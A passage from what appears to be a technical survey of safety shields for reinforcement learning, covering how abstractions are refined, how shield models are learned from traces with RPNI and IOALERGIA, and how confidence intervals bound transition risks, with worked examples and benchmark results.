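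The shield minimises a long-run average cost instead of using a list of forbidden states. The cost is the imbalance between the longest north–south queue and the longest east–west queue, plus a fixed penalty each time the shield overrides the controller. Because the cost is averaged, a rare disaster can have little effect on it. An accident with a cost of 1,000 units that happens once in a million steps adds only 0.001 to the average.

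In the first experiment, a controller at a simulated crossing switched the lights every 20 seconds. After 500 one-second steps, the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65 per cent. After a set-up period of 1,000 steps, the algorithm rebuilt the model and the shield every 500 steps. The caps grew as follows when overruling the controller cost 5 units (the numbers of states follow from the caps):

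| Step | Caps (north, south, east, west) | States in the capped model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 512 |
| 1,000 | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 1,250 |
| 2,000 | (5, 4, 6, 4) | 2,100 |
| 3,000 | (6, 6, 8, 4) | 4,410 |
| 4,500 and later | (8, 7, 11, 4) | 8,640 |

Raising the four caps separately kept the model much smaller than the 41,472 states it would have needed with every cap at 11. The shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with the controller alone. When overruling the controller carried a penalty of 7 or 9 units, the shields intervened little until several updates had raised the caps. This was partly because a model with caps of 3 cannot represent an imbalance greater than 3, and it represents none at all when 20 cars are waiting in the north and 3 in the east.

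In a second experiment, shields at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki handled traffic diverted from a blocked highway, and waiting times were again orders of magnitude lower than with controllers that could not adapt. However, neither experiment included a shield with fixed caps, so they do not measure how much the splitting itself contributed. Pranger and colleagues left tests with deep reinforcement learning to future work.

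### Why the capped model is not an over-approximation

The problem is in the definition of the capped model's transitions. For a capped state s, an action a and a next state s′, Pranger and colleagues define the probability as

P_capped(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s, a, s″),

where the sum runs over all concrete states s″ that become s′ when the caps apply. The sum treats the destinations correctly: if a queue can grow from 3 to 4 cars, the model counts that as staying at "3 or more". But there is no such sum over starting states. On the right-hand side, s is the one concrete state in which the queue is exactly at the cap. The cell "3 or more" therefore behaves as if it always contained three cars.

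Suppose a green light shortens a queue by one car with probability 0.5 at each step. A queue of ten cars counts as 3, so the model gives it a 0.5 probability of falling to 2 at the next step. The actual queue would take at least eight steps to shrink to two cars.

A transition can also be missing. Suppose drivers who see ten cars waiting in the north turn off and join the eastern queue, which can then grow by two cars in one step. With only three cars in the north, nobody turns off. The capped model copies the three-car case, so it lacks the two-car jump and is not an over-approximation. Brorholt and colleagues' rule for cells would include the jump, but applying it here requires knowing how queues behave at lengths nobody has yet observed.

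Raising the cap to 11 would put the ten-car queue in its own cell and restore the transition, provided the uncapped model contains it. The new top cell, "11 or more", would then have the same problem. This does little harm in a system that aims only for low average waiting times, as long as very long queues are rare. It could matter more in a safety shield, because the states beyond those observed so far may be the dangerous ones.

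### Drawing boxes around accidents

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) splits cells in response to accidents. It assumes the agent knows nothing about its environment, so every state counts as safe until the agent enters an unsafe one.

The algorithm covers all the unsafe states visited so far with as few boxes as possible, while keeping the share of visited safe states inside those boxes below a limit. This limit was 5 per cent in three of the four test environments. When an accident occurs in a box labelled safe, the algorithm puts a small box around the new unsafe state and splits the old box around it. To limit the number of boxes, it also merges neighbours that have the same label and whose estimated probabilities of moving to a safe or an unsafe region are nearly the same under every action. In one test this reduced 3,200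 concrete states to 30 abstract ones.

The algorithm builds a model of the transitions between these boxes, estimating their probabilities from observed frequencies. If accidents become too frequent, a model checker looks for small parts of the model in which the agent is likely to reach an unsafe state. The agent then trains offline on logged transitions that match those parts and receives a penalty for each simulated accident. The penalties make the agent less likely to choose the same actions again, but the algorithm does not block any action.

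Ji and Filieri guarantee that every unsafe state visited so far lies in a box labelled unsafe. Splitting preserves this property, but an unsafe state that the agent has not yet visited can still lie in a box labelled safe. They also prove that every reachable unsafe state will eventually get the right label, because the agent never stops exploring and so will eventually enter each one. An agent in the real world would therefore have to go through every possible accident before its labels were complete.

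The rate at which safe states are mislabelled "unsafe" eventually falls below any chosen bound with high probability, although a safe passage narrower than the smallest allowed box may stay mislabelled. If some policy earns the maximum reward and meets the safety requirement, learning converges to such a policy.

In experiments on three grid worlds and a simulated Mars rover, the share of training episodes without an accident rose in every case. It rose from 68 to 78 per cent for the rover and from 30 to 57 per cent in the grid world with the largest gain, where 43 per cent of episodes still ended in an accident. The abstract reports an average reduction in safety violations of 40.3 per cent compared with standard learners, but the published rates show that this figure is the average relative increase in the share of safe episodes. Accidents fell by about 29 per cent on average.

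### Excluding traps from the specification

Sometimes the coarse regions are in the specification. For example, a task may require a robot to reach a middle area and then a goal, but part of the middle area may be a trap that the robot can never leave. If the robot enters the middle area through the trap, it meets the first requirement but can no longer meet the second.

AutoSpec, presented by Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, repairs such specifications. It represents a task as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are subtasks of the form "get from this region to that one while staying within these states". A reinforcement learner trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples some of its runs and tries four changes in turn:

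- It shrinks the target to the part inside the convex hull of the states that successful runs reached (the smallest convex region that contains them), and removes the area around the last states of unsafe runs from the permitted region.
- It adds a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
- It separates starting states that led to success from those that led to failure with a flat boundary, and keeps only the successful side.
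- It looks for a detour through other regions in the graph.

It adopts the first change that lifts the success rate above the threshold.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. This holds even if the data are sparse or the boundary is badly placed, because AutoSpec only makes the requirements stricter. But for the same reason, a shield that enforced the refined specification would block at least as many actions as before.

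In a grid of nine rooms where part of the goal region was a trap, excluding the trap raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent. In randomly generated worlds with 100 rooms, AutoSpec reached about 60 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without refinement. The theorem covers only runs that satisfy the refined specification, so it does not apply to the remaining 40 per cent. The method also needs some successes to learn from. With a learner that explored all subtasks but each only a little, several edges had a success rate of zero, and AutoSpec could not refine them.

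### Splitting where verification fails

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) refines the abstraction when a verifier finds a counterexample, as in counterexample-guided refinement, but does so while the agent is still learning. It assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

The state space starts as a coarse grid of boxes. The neural network that controls the agent receives only the lower and upper bounds of the current box, so it must choose the same action for every state inside, which makes verification much easier. For each box, the verifier takes the network's action, calculates the smallest and largest value each variable can have at the next step, and adds a transition to every box that overlaps these ranges.

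One of their examples is a car in a valley, with position p and velocity v. For a box with p between 0 and 0.2, v between 0 and 0.02 and an acceleration of 0.001, the next position is p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), which lies between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not follow from its formula. An upper bound of 0.0165 would leave out real successors, the one kind of error that this construction cannot tolerate.)

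If the verifier finds a box that violates the specification, the algorithm halves it, but only along the variables that the specification mentions. For the requirement that the car reach the hilltop, it splits the position range into 0–0.1 and 0.1–0.2 and leaves the velocity range alone. Splitting every variable would produce 2ⁿ new boxes in n dimensions. The agent then trains again on the finer boxes, and the cycle repeats until verification succeeds. Jin and colleagues do not check whether a counterexample is spurious. A spurious one adds rounds of training, but the final proof still holds because the verifier recalculates all the transitions from the dynamics.

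Across six control tasks, every network trained this way passed verification, and simulations found no violations. An existing verification tool completed only 8 of 16 comparable checks on conventionally trained networks, and simulation revealed violations in 3 of the other 8. Verification took between about one second and 54 minutes. The proof covers the finished policy, so unlike a shield, it offers no protection during training.

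### Triggers and guarantees compared

| Method | What triggers a split | Basis for the refinement | What stays guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranger and colleagues | A queue longer than the cap | Estimates for the state at the cap | No safety property |
| Ji and Filieri | An accident in a box labelled safe | Visited states and observed frequencies | Correct labels for unsafe states already visited |
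| AutoSpec | A low success rate on a subtask | Sampled runs | Runs that meet the new specification also meet the old one |
| Trainify | A failed verification | Known dynamics | The specification, once verification succeeds |

Of the four, only Trainify combines splitting with a proof about everything the agent might encounter, and it derives that proof from the known dynamics. None of them splits a cell because the shield is blocking a harmless action there, although a conservative shield needs such splits.

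Moore's rule of splitting at the border suggests that an algorithm could split a cell when the shield blocks an action there but allows it in a neighbouring cell. In the coarse tank, this would pick out exactly the top and bottom cells. The algorithm could find such cells from the shield's table alone, without accidents or data about the blocked action. It would still need a bound on the dynamics to unblock any action safely.

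## Learning the abstract states from recorded traces

Splitting needs some initial cells, or at least variables along which to cut. Automata learning, a field older than shielded reinforcement learning, instead starts from a set of traces, each a sequence of actions and observations from the start of an episode. It treats every distinct history in the traces as a separate state, then merges histories after which the environment seems to behave alike. The designer still decides what the shield observes, which may be as little as "collision" or "no collision", but the algorithm determines how many abstract states there are and which histories belong to each. These states can carry memory, so two moments that look the same count as different states if what happened before them affects what happens next.

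### A pump with hidden heat

Suppose a pump has two actions, run and rest, and the shield observes only whether the pump is fine or has overheated. Unknown to the designer, the pump has a heat level that starts at 0. Each run raises the level by one and each rest lowers it by one (never below 0). A run at level 2 overheats the pump and ends the episode. The log contains three traces:

- run, run, run, with overheating on the last run
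- run, rest, run, without trouble
- run, run, rest, run, without trouble

A prefix tree stores these traces with one node per history, so traces that begin alike share their first nodes.

| Node | History | What the log shows next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | run: fine, to node 1 |
| 1 | run | rest: fine, to node 2; run: fine, to node 3 |
| 2 | run, rest | run: fine, to node 4 |
| 3 | run, run | rest: fine, to node 5; run: overheats |
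| 4 | run, rest, run | nothing |
| 5 | run, run, rest | run: fine, to node 6 |
| 6 | run, run, rest, run | nothing |

The tree only reproduces the log, so a shield built from it could block the third run in a row at the start of an episode, but no other action. To generalise, the RPNI algorithm (regular positive and negative inference) takes the nodes in order of depth and tries to merge each one with the states it has already accepted, oldest first. It adopts the first merge that contradicts no observation. If every merge fails, the node becomes a new state.

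One merge can force others. If two nodes are the same state, then the same action with the same observation must lead to the same state from both, so their successors have to merge too. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call these implied merges. For the pump, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It tries to merge node 1 with node 0. A run leads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3, so node 3 would have to join them. But a run overheats the pump at node 3 and not at node 0. The merge fails, and node 1 becomes a state.
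2. It tries node 2 with node 0. A run is fine at both, which forces node 4 to merge with node 1. Nothing follows node 4 in the log, so nothing contradicts this, and the algorithm accepts the merge.
3. It tries node 3 with nodes 0 and 1. Both merges fail because a run overheats the pump only at node 3, which becomes a state.
4. It tries node 5 with node 0. This forces node 6 to merge with node 1, again without a contradiction, and the algorithm accepts.

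The resulting model has three states, the same as the number of heat levels in the pump. The merge in step 2 is correct because a run followed by a rest returns the pump to level 0. Because of the merge, the shield now blocks a further run after the sequence run, rest, run, run, although no trace contains that sequence.

The merge in step 4 is wrong. After run, run, rest, the pump is at level 1, but the model returns it to the initial state, as if one rest cooled a hot pump completely. The shield therefore permits two more runs, and the second one overheats the pump.

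This accident adds a fourth trace, in which a run at node 6 overheats the pump. When the algorithm rebuilds the model, merging node 5 with node 0 would again force node 6 to merge with node 1, but the merge now fails because a run at node 1 doesn't overheat the pump. The algorithm next tries merging node 5 with node 1, which forces node 6 to merge with node 3. A run overheats the pump at both node 6 and node 3, so the algorithm accepts the merge. A rest now leads from hot to warm, as it does in the real pump. The model still has three states, with one transition redirected.

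In the log from before the accident, node 2 and node 5 each fitted node 1 as well as they fitted node 0, so the algorithm had no evidence for preferring the correct merge. It chose the older state both times and was right once, by chance. Evidence-driven state merging, a variant that prefers the merge with the most supporting observations, would have scored these alternatives equally.

### Asking for evidence before merging

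Waga and colleagues build their dynamic shields with a variant of RPNI. Their model is a machine that takes the agent's action and the environment's move as input at each step. Together with its current state, these determine its output and next state. In the water tank, the environment's moves are the amounts that flow in and out, which the shield observes. They then solve the usual game to obtain the shield.

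This kind of determinism allows a single trace to refute a merge. If the same history could end in different outputs, the algorithm could not even build its tree. Waga and colleagues therefore removed all randomness from their benchmarks except what the shield can observe as a move of the environment. For instance, the racing benchmark always uses the same track.

When the log is short, RPNI merges too many states because it has little evidence against merging them. Waga and colleagues worry mainly about false alarms. Early in training, the original algorithm often treats safe actions as unsafe, so the shield blocks exploration that the learner needs. Their variant merges two states only if the log contains the same sequence of actions and observations starting from both, and that sequence is longer than a threshold.

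With a threshold of one step, the variant would reject both merges from the pump's first three traces, since each pair of nodes has only one step in common. It would lose the foresight that the correct merge provided and would not prevent the accident, because the shield permits untried actions. After the accident, nodes 1 and 5 have two steps in common (a run that is fine, then a run that overheats the pump), so the variant merges them. It cannot merge node 2 until it has a longer trace.

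The threshold changes during training. If L is the maximum length of an episode and m the mean length so far, it is

min(⌈L − m⌉ / m, 5).

In the driving benchmark, an episode lasts at most 45 steps. The threshold is 4 when the mean episode length is 9 steps and 0.5 when it is 30. As the agent survives longer, the algorithm merges states almost as freely as the original RPNI. The threshold depends only on episode length, so it also stays high when an agent reaches its goal quickly. Waga and colleagues leave a closer study of the threshold to future work. The AALpy library that von Berg and Aichernig describe would make such a study easier, since users can define their own merge criteria in a few lines of Python.

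### What the safety theorem assumes

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield keeps every policy safe, whatever the environment does, if the learned machine abstracts the real one. That is, the learned machine must define a response to every sequence of moves that is possible in reality, and its output must match the real machine's. This condition is a version of the soundness condition for models without probabilities. The pump's first model failed it because it predicted "fine" where the real pump overheated.

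The premise holds if the log includes a characteristic set of traces, because RPNI then returns a correct model. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) explains that the algorithm identifies the target from such a set, and that further correct examples do not change the result. The pump's first three traces were not a characteristic set, since a fourth changed the model. But a designer cannot tell from the log alone whether it contains one, because the definition refers to the real machine, which is unknown.

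A shield makes this harder by blocking actions that some of the required traces contain. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that the log may never include a characteristic set, however long training lasts. They argue that it will eventually include one for at least the part of the environment that the shield leaves open, provided that the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. Under these conditions, the shield is safe in the limit.

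This argument doesn't show how many episodes it takes for the shield to become safe. It also relies on the agent trying dangerous actions for as long as the shield permits them. Nor does it show that the shield will eventually permit a harmless action that a wrong merge has blocked, since the trace that would refute the merge may never occur.

### Seven benchmarks with dynamic shields

For each of seven benchmarks, Waga and colleagues trained 30 controllers with a dynamic shield and 30 without one. Each run lasted 100,000 to 500,000 steps. They then tested the best controller from each run over 30 episodes. The safe rate is the share of those episodes without a violation.

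| Benchmark | Training episodes with a violation, unshielded | Same, shielded | Change | Final safe rate, unshielded | Same, shielded | Extra time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterTank | 1,884 | 177 | −91% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70 |
| GridWorld | 6,996 | 5,623 | −20% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 73 |
| CliffWalk | 1,493 | 478 | −68% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 38 | −99.6% | 0.57 | 1.00 | 5 |
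| SelfDrivingCar | 6,403 | 5,662 | −12% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 154 |
| SideWalk | 374 | 273 | −27% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 94 |
| CarRacing | 180 | 42 | −77% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81 |

Violations fell in every benchmark. The drop in SideWalk could be due to chance, because the counts there varied by more than 300 from run to run. The drops in the other benchmarks are too large to be due to chance.

In Taxi and CarRacing, the shield had an advantage that the table does not show, because the algorithm could learn from mild events how to avoid serious ones. A taxi that hits a wall only sometimes breaks down. Waga and colleagues counted only the breakdowns, but the shield's specification forbade hitting a wall at all. In CarRacing, they counted cars that left the road and kept spinning, while the shield was to prevent the car from staying off the road. A learned shield is more useful when its designer can specify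 near misses and not only the accident itself.

The clearest failure is GridWorld, where two robots move on a five-by-five grid and the shielded robot must hit neither the walls nor the other robot. The shield observes the other robot's moves, but its outputs show only collisions, so the learned states have to reconstruct 625 possible pairs of positions from the history. The final controllers were less safe with the shield than without it, and their mean reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suggest that the merging generalised too far and blocked useful exploration.

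They also tested safe padding, an earlier method that learns a model with one state per observation and keeps the agent away from areas that the model marks as risky. It reduced violations in Taxi and CarRacing, though by less than the dynamic shield did. In the other five environments, it led to slightly more violations than using no shield. One reason is that it doesn't merge states, so an accident in one state provides little information about others. Another is that it treats a state as unsafe if any action there is harmful, and often finds no safe action.

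Merging adds computing time because the algorithm has to search through many combinations of nodes. The largest overhead was 153.7 minutes, in SelfDrivingCar, where the total time rose from 14 minutes to 168.

### Merging when outcomes are random

On a slippery floor, the same actions can take a robot to different places. If the robot slides after one history and not after another, the two histories may still lead to the same state. A single trace can no longer rule out merging two histories, so the algorithm needs repeated observations and a statistical test.

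Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, use IOALERGIA for this purpose, an algorithm from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*. IOALERGIA adds counts to the prefix tree and compares frequencies. Suppose an action led to a certain observation in f₁ of n₁ attempts at one node and in f₂ of n₂ attempts at another. The two nodes pass the test if

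|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

Two nodes can merge only if they have the same current observation and pass this test for every action and outcome, and their successors must also meet these conditions. When no more nodes can merge, the algorithm divides the counts by their totals to get the transition probabilities. These are point estimates, which are single values with no margin of error.

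The parameter ε limits the chance of separating two nodes that belong together, but no parameter limits the chance of merging two that differ, which is the error that hides a danger. If one node has no data for an action, the test passes automatically.

The warehouse robot slid in 8 of 20 attempts from the west of its cell and in none of 20 from the east. Suppose the shield observes only the cell, and one history leads to the west of it and another to the east. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.61, but the observed frequencies differ by only 0.40. Twenty attempts from each side are therefore not enough evidence to separate the nodes for the two histories, and IOALERGIA would merge them.

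| Risk at one node (the other has none) | Attempts needed at each node to keep them apart (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 47 |
| 5% | about 2,950 |
| 0.5% | about 295,000 |

These figures assume that the observed frequencies equal the true risks. Until the log holds that much data, the merged state averages the two risks, as the unsplit cell did. A smaller ε makes the test easier to pass, which makes the model smaller. Mao and colleagues choose ε using a score that rises with fit to the data and falls with model size, neither of which measures safety.

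Mao and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data, the learned model converges to the true one in both structure and probabilities. Their result assumes that the data come from a policy that keeps choosing every action, but a shield is designed to block some actions. They give no guarantee for a finite log. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) includes a test on a small grid world that IOALERGIA could in principle learn exactly. The model IOALERGIA produced had ten states and could not generate some of the observations in the test set. A shield built on such a model would not account for some real transitions.

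### When one observation hides two states

IOALERGIA can handle randomness only if, after a given state and action, each possible observation leads to exactly one next state. For example, a robot may slide unpredictably as long as the shield can determine the robot's new state from the next observation.

Mao and colleagues tested what happens otherwise with a simulated slot machine. The player spins one of three reels at a time, and the middle reel has two kinds of bar symbol that look identical but affect the other reels differently. When the first two reels show bars and the third has yet to spin, the next spin completes three bars with probability 0.30 if the middle bar is of one kind and 0.05 if it is of the other. The learned models did not separate the two kinds, and put the highest probability at between 0.03 and 0.07, even with millions of symbols of data.

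If three bars were an accident rather than a prize, a shield that tolerated a 10 per cent risk would permit a spin with a 30 per cent risk. The models were still good at predicting the overall chance of each prize from the start of a game, so checking those figures would not have revealed the problem.

### Twenty-four slippery gridworlds

Tappler and colleagues tested learned shields in worlds where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a pit. On some tiles it may slip in a fixed direction. The agent receives its coordinates, but the shield receives only the terrain type and which of the four neighbouring tiles are pits. The researchers wrote this observation function by hand. Tiles with the same observation can still become different abstract states if the agent reaches them by different routes.

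Training consisted of 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, with at most 200 steps per episode. The agent had no effective shield in the first round. After each round, IOALERGIA learned a new model from all traces so far, and a solver computed a new shield from it. The shield looked two steps ahead and permitted an action if its chance of avoiding the pits was at least 95 per cent of the best action's chance. The 24 worlds came in three shapes and eight sizes, and Tappler and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times.

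In the zigzag worlds, the direct route to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits. Shielded and unshielded agents did almost equally well in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, both consistently fell into pits at first. The shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, the unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. But the shielded agents' results varied more between repetitions, and in the largest world the number of falls still differed widely at the end of training.

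The worlds with walls showed a similar pattern, with less variation. The shield made hardly any difference in the three smallest worlds but helped in the larger ones. In the largest, all 30 shielded agents found a reliable route after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents did not consistently find one within 30,000.

In the "slippery shortcuts" worlds, the shield hardly affected the reward or the number of falls, at any size. The pits there lie farther from the best routes, and the agents learned to avoid them without help.

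Tappler and colleagues explain this by the size of the learned models. In the three smallest walls worlds, the model had slightly more states than the world has tiles, so it was no more compact than the agent's table of action values. In the larger worlds, the model was smaller than the world, and the shield helped more as the gap widened. The models grew because the log was finite and because the observation function gives different tiles the same label, so IOALERGIA needs extra states to track where the agent might be.

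### Grouping actions by a learned encoding

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, also start without a model and never build one. Their system, ADVICE, learns which combinations of state and action resemble past accidents. It works with continuous states and actions, such as the distance readings and motor commands of a driving robot.

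The agent first runs for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE labels a state–action pair unsafe if it led directly to a collision, and safe if it led directly to the goal or was the first of an episode. It leaves out all other pairs. A neural network then learns to compress each labelled pair into a short list of numbers, its encoding, so that pairs with the same label have encodings close together and pairs with different labels have encodings far apart.

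When the trained agent proposes an action, ADVICE encodes it with the current state and finds the five nearest encodings in its data. In the standard setting, it permits the action if at least four of the five are safe. Otherwise it searches a grid of alternatives and substitutes the safe one with the highest expected reward. If no alternative passes, it allows the original action.

A group of nearby encodings serves as an abstract state, but it has no transitions, so there is no game to solve and no winning region. ADVICE labels only the last action before a collision as unsafe. If a robot is moving too fast to stop, the action that made the crash unavoidable may lie several steps back, among the pairs that ADVICE left out. The paper's theorems bound the chance of misclassifying a pair, assuming that the encodings deviate from their correct positions by normally distributed noise, but they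 guarantee nothing about the environment.

ADVICE also adjusts how many safe neighbours it requires, from three to five, by comparing the collision rate over the last 3 episodes with the rate over the last 25. Bethell and colleagues intend the shield to relax when the agent behaves safely, but their published formula rarely allows it. For the shield to relax, the 3-episode rate must fall below p − √(p(1 − p)), where p is the 25-episode rate. This threshold is positive only if p is above one half, so the shield can't relax for an agent that collides in a fifth of its episodes, though it can still become stricter.

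In simulated navigation tasks with five runs each, ADVICE roughly halved violations compared with other methods for unknown environments. Its agents took longer routes around obstacles and earned less reward, but the difference nearly disappeared when episodes could last twice as long. Bethell and colleagues point out that their shield starts to work after 500 to 1,000 episodes, compared with about 10,000 for Tappler and colleagues' approach, but they did not run the two on the same tasks.

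### Why the first accidents still happen

None of these methods can prevent the first violations, because each learns what is dangerous from examples of danger. In the pump example, if the log contains no overheating, every node in the tree has the observation "fine". No merge can then produce a contradiction, so RPNI merges the whole tree into one state, and the shield permits everything. This result is correct given the data, which could equally have come from a pump that never overheats. Similarly, IOALERGIA cannot assign a probability to a transition into a pit until an agent has fallen into one, and ADVICE has no unsafe pairs to learn from until a violation occurs. Tappler and colleagues accept this as a consequence of starting without a model.

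Merging and encoding can reduce the number of accidents of the same kind. The number that remains depends on how well the method generalises, and it can be large. For example, the water tank still overflowed, ran dry or had its valve switched too often in 177 training episodes.

The alternative is to give the shield information from elsewhere. Bethell and colleagues trained a shield in one simulated environment and moved it to a similar one, where it reduced violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes. The early accidents then happen in the first environment, which may be a simulator. Heck and colleagues note that learned models would need formal guarantees of their accuracy to make safety provable. Brorholt and colleagues' shield starts with a known transition graph, which gives the possible next states without their probabilities. It can therefore identify from the first step which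 actions might lead to an accident, and has to learn only how likely that is.

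## Narrowing transition probabilities with more samples

If the designer already knows the transition graph, as Brorholt and colleagues assume, refinement is gradual. More samples narrow the range of probabilities that the shield must allow for, and the shield permits an action once the worst probability in that range is tolerable.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives north from a cell and either reaches the intended cell or slides into the forklift lane. The log first holds 200 attempts with 4 slides, and much later 20,000 attempts with 400 slides. The observed risk is 2 per cent both times, and the shield's limit is 5 per cent.

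### Four estimates of the same risk

Write n for the number of attempts and k for the number of slides. The raw frequency k/n would let the action through from the start, even after a single attempt without a slide. A common remedy is smoothing, which starts every count above zero, as the traffic shield did. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use the estimate

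(k + w − 1) / (n + m(w − 1)),

where m is the number of possible next states and w is a chosen weight. With w = 10, each next state begins with nine imaginary occurrences. The estimated risk of a slide is then 6.0 per cent after 200 attempts and 2.0 per cent after 20,000.

Smoothing pulls every estimate towards 1/m, whether that is higher or lower, so it can make the shield less cautious. If the robot could end up in any of 50 places and 20 of 200 attempts ended in the lane, the smoothed estimate for the lane would be 29/650, or 4.5 per cent, and the shield would permit an action that had failed one time in ten.

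Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample, the true probability differs from k/n by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

If a model has 100 transitions and the designer accepts a 10 per cent chance of at least one error, dividing that chance equally gives δ = 0.001 for each transition. The margin is then 13.8 percentage points after 200 attempts and 1.4 points after 20,000. The observed risk stays at 2 per cent, but the upper bound on the true risk falls from 15.8 to 3.4 per cent, so the shield blocks the action at first and permits it after about 4,200 attempts.

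The formula in Brorholt and colleagues' paper omits the square root, probably by misprint, since the work they build on includes it. Without the root, the margin after 200 attempts would be 1.9 percentage points and the upper bound 3.9 per cent, so the shield would permit the action some 4,000 attempts too early.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, whose zero-count case gave the bounds for the tank's surge, is tighter than Hoeffding's for rare events. Its upper end is the largest probability at which k or fewer slides in n attempts has a chance of at least δ/2. Hoeffding's margin does not depend on k, so it has to be wide enough for an outcome that happens half the time, whose frequency varies most from sample to sample. For the robot, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 7.6 per cent after 200 attempts and 2.3 per cent after 20,000. It drops below 5 per cent at about 500 attempts, an eighth of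 the number required with Hoeffding's. Meggendorfer and colleagues confirm that both intervals have at least the stated confidence whatever the true probability is. Some popular textbook intervals, such as the Wald interval, can fall short of it when samples are few.

The fourth method, linearly updated intervals, starts from a prior interval from L to U and treats it as if it rested on s earlier samples. After n attempts with k slides, the new ends are

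(sL + k) / (s + n) and (sU + k) / (s + n).

Suilen and colleagues use a larger s when new data agree with the interval and a smaller s when the data conflict with it, which gives conflicting data more weight. With their settings (a prior from 0.01 to 99.99 per cent and s between 5 and 10), the robot's upper bound is 6.7 per cent after 200 attempts and 2.0 per cent after 20,000.

| Estimator | Upper estimate of risk, 4 slides in 200 | Same, 400 slides in 20,000 | Finite-sample guarantee |
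|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed point estimate | 6.0% | 2.0% | no |
| Hoeffding | 15.8% | 3.4% | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7.6% | 2.3% | yes |
| Linearly updated | 6.7% | 2.0% | no |

Linearly updated intervals narrow in proportion to 1/n, but the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the intervals become less reliable as data accumulate. If the true risk is 2 per cent, the upper bound is never below the true risk after a single update on 200 attempts, but it is below it nearly a third of the time after a single update on 20,000.

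*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) states that a model learned this way may not include the true MDP, but describes the intervals as tighter and still sound in practice. Its experiments set s to 0, which by the formula makes both ends of the interval equal the observed frequency after the first update.

One advantage of linear updating is that it can follow a changing environment. A new interval doesn't have to lie inside the old one, and a cap on s limits the weight of old data. When Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities of a test environment partway through learning, only linear updating found the best policy both before and after the change. They left Hoeffding intervals out of that test because the Hoeffding guarantee assumes fixed probabilities.

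That guarantee also assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Kueffner and colleagues show that a shield needs wider intervals if it recomputes them after every batch.

The size of the model again has little effect on the margins. With a million transitions instead of 100 and the same overall chance of error, Hoeffding's margins would be only about 50 per cent wider. Meggendorfer and colleagues further reduce the number of samples needed by using the graph's structure. When an action has just two possible next states, for instance, estimating one probability also gives the other. Together with tighter intervals, these techniques cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in their tests.

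### What a split costs in samples

Halving a cell leaves each half with half the samples, which multiplies Hoeffding's margin by √2. Restoring the old margin in both halves takes twice as many samples in total.

Suppose the designer splits the robot's cell into eight equal parts after 20,000 attempts, and the samples and slides are spread evenly. Each part has 2,500 attempts, a margin of 3.9 points and an upper bound of 5.9 per cent. The shield permitted the action in the whole cell but now blocks it in all eight parts. Also dividing the error allowance δ among the parts raises the bound to 6.4 per cent. In practice the samples would not be spread evenly, and a part that the robot rarely enters would have a wider margin.

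The same split helps if the danger is concentrated. If all 400 slides happened in one part, the observed risk is 16 per cent there and zero elsewhere. The shield then blocks the dangerous part, which it used to permit, and still permits the other seven, where the upper bound is 3.9 per cent. So a split helps when the difference it reveals is larger than the uncertainty it adds. Tighter intervals allow finer cells. With Clopper–Pearson and the same δ for every part, 20,000 evenly spread attempts would support about 40 parts instead of four.

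### Planning against the worst model in the set

Assigning an interval to every transition probability defines an interval MDP, which represents all MDPs whose probabilities lie within those intervals. Interval MDPs are the most common kind of robust MDP, a model that gives each action in each state a set of possible probability distributions over next states. A solver assumes that an adversary picks from each set the distribution that makes an accident most likely.

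The adversary's worst-case choice in an interval MDP is easy to compute. Suppose driving on can take the robot to a clear aisle, where the remaining risk is 0, to the edge of a ramp, where it is 0.3, or into the forklift lane, where it is 1. The probability intervals are 60–95 per cent for the aisle, 10–30 per cent for the ramp and 0–3.4 per cent for the lane. The adversary first gives each state its lower bound, which accounts for 70 per cent. It then assigns the remaining 30 per cent to the most dangerous states first: 3.4 points to the lane, 20 to the ramp and 6.6 to the aisle. The worst-case risk is 0.034 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.3, or about 12 per cent.

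Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build this step into the recursion that computes risk. Their worst-case Bellman operator B takes a table β, with one risk value per state, and produces a new one:

(Bβ)(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

(Bβ)(s) = min over a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′).

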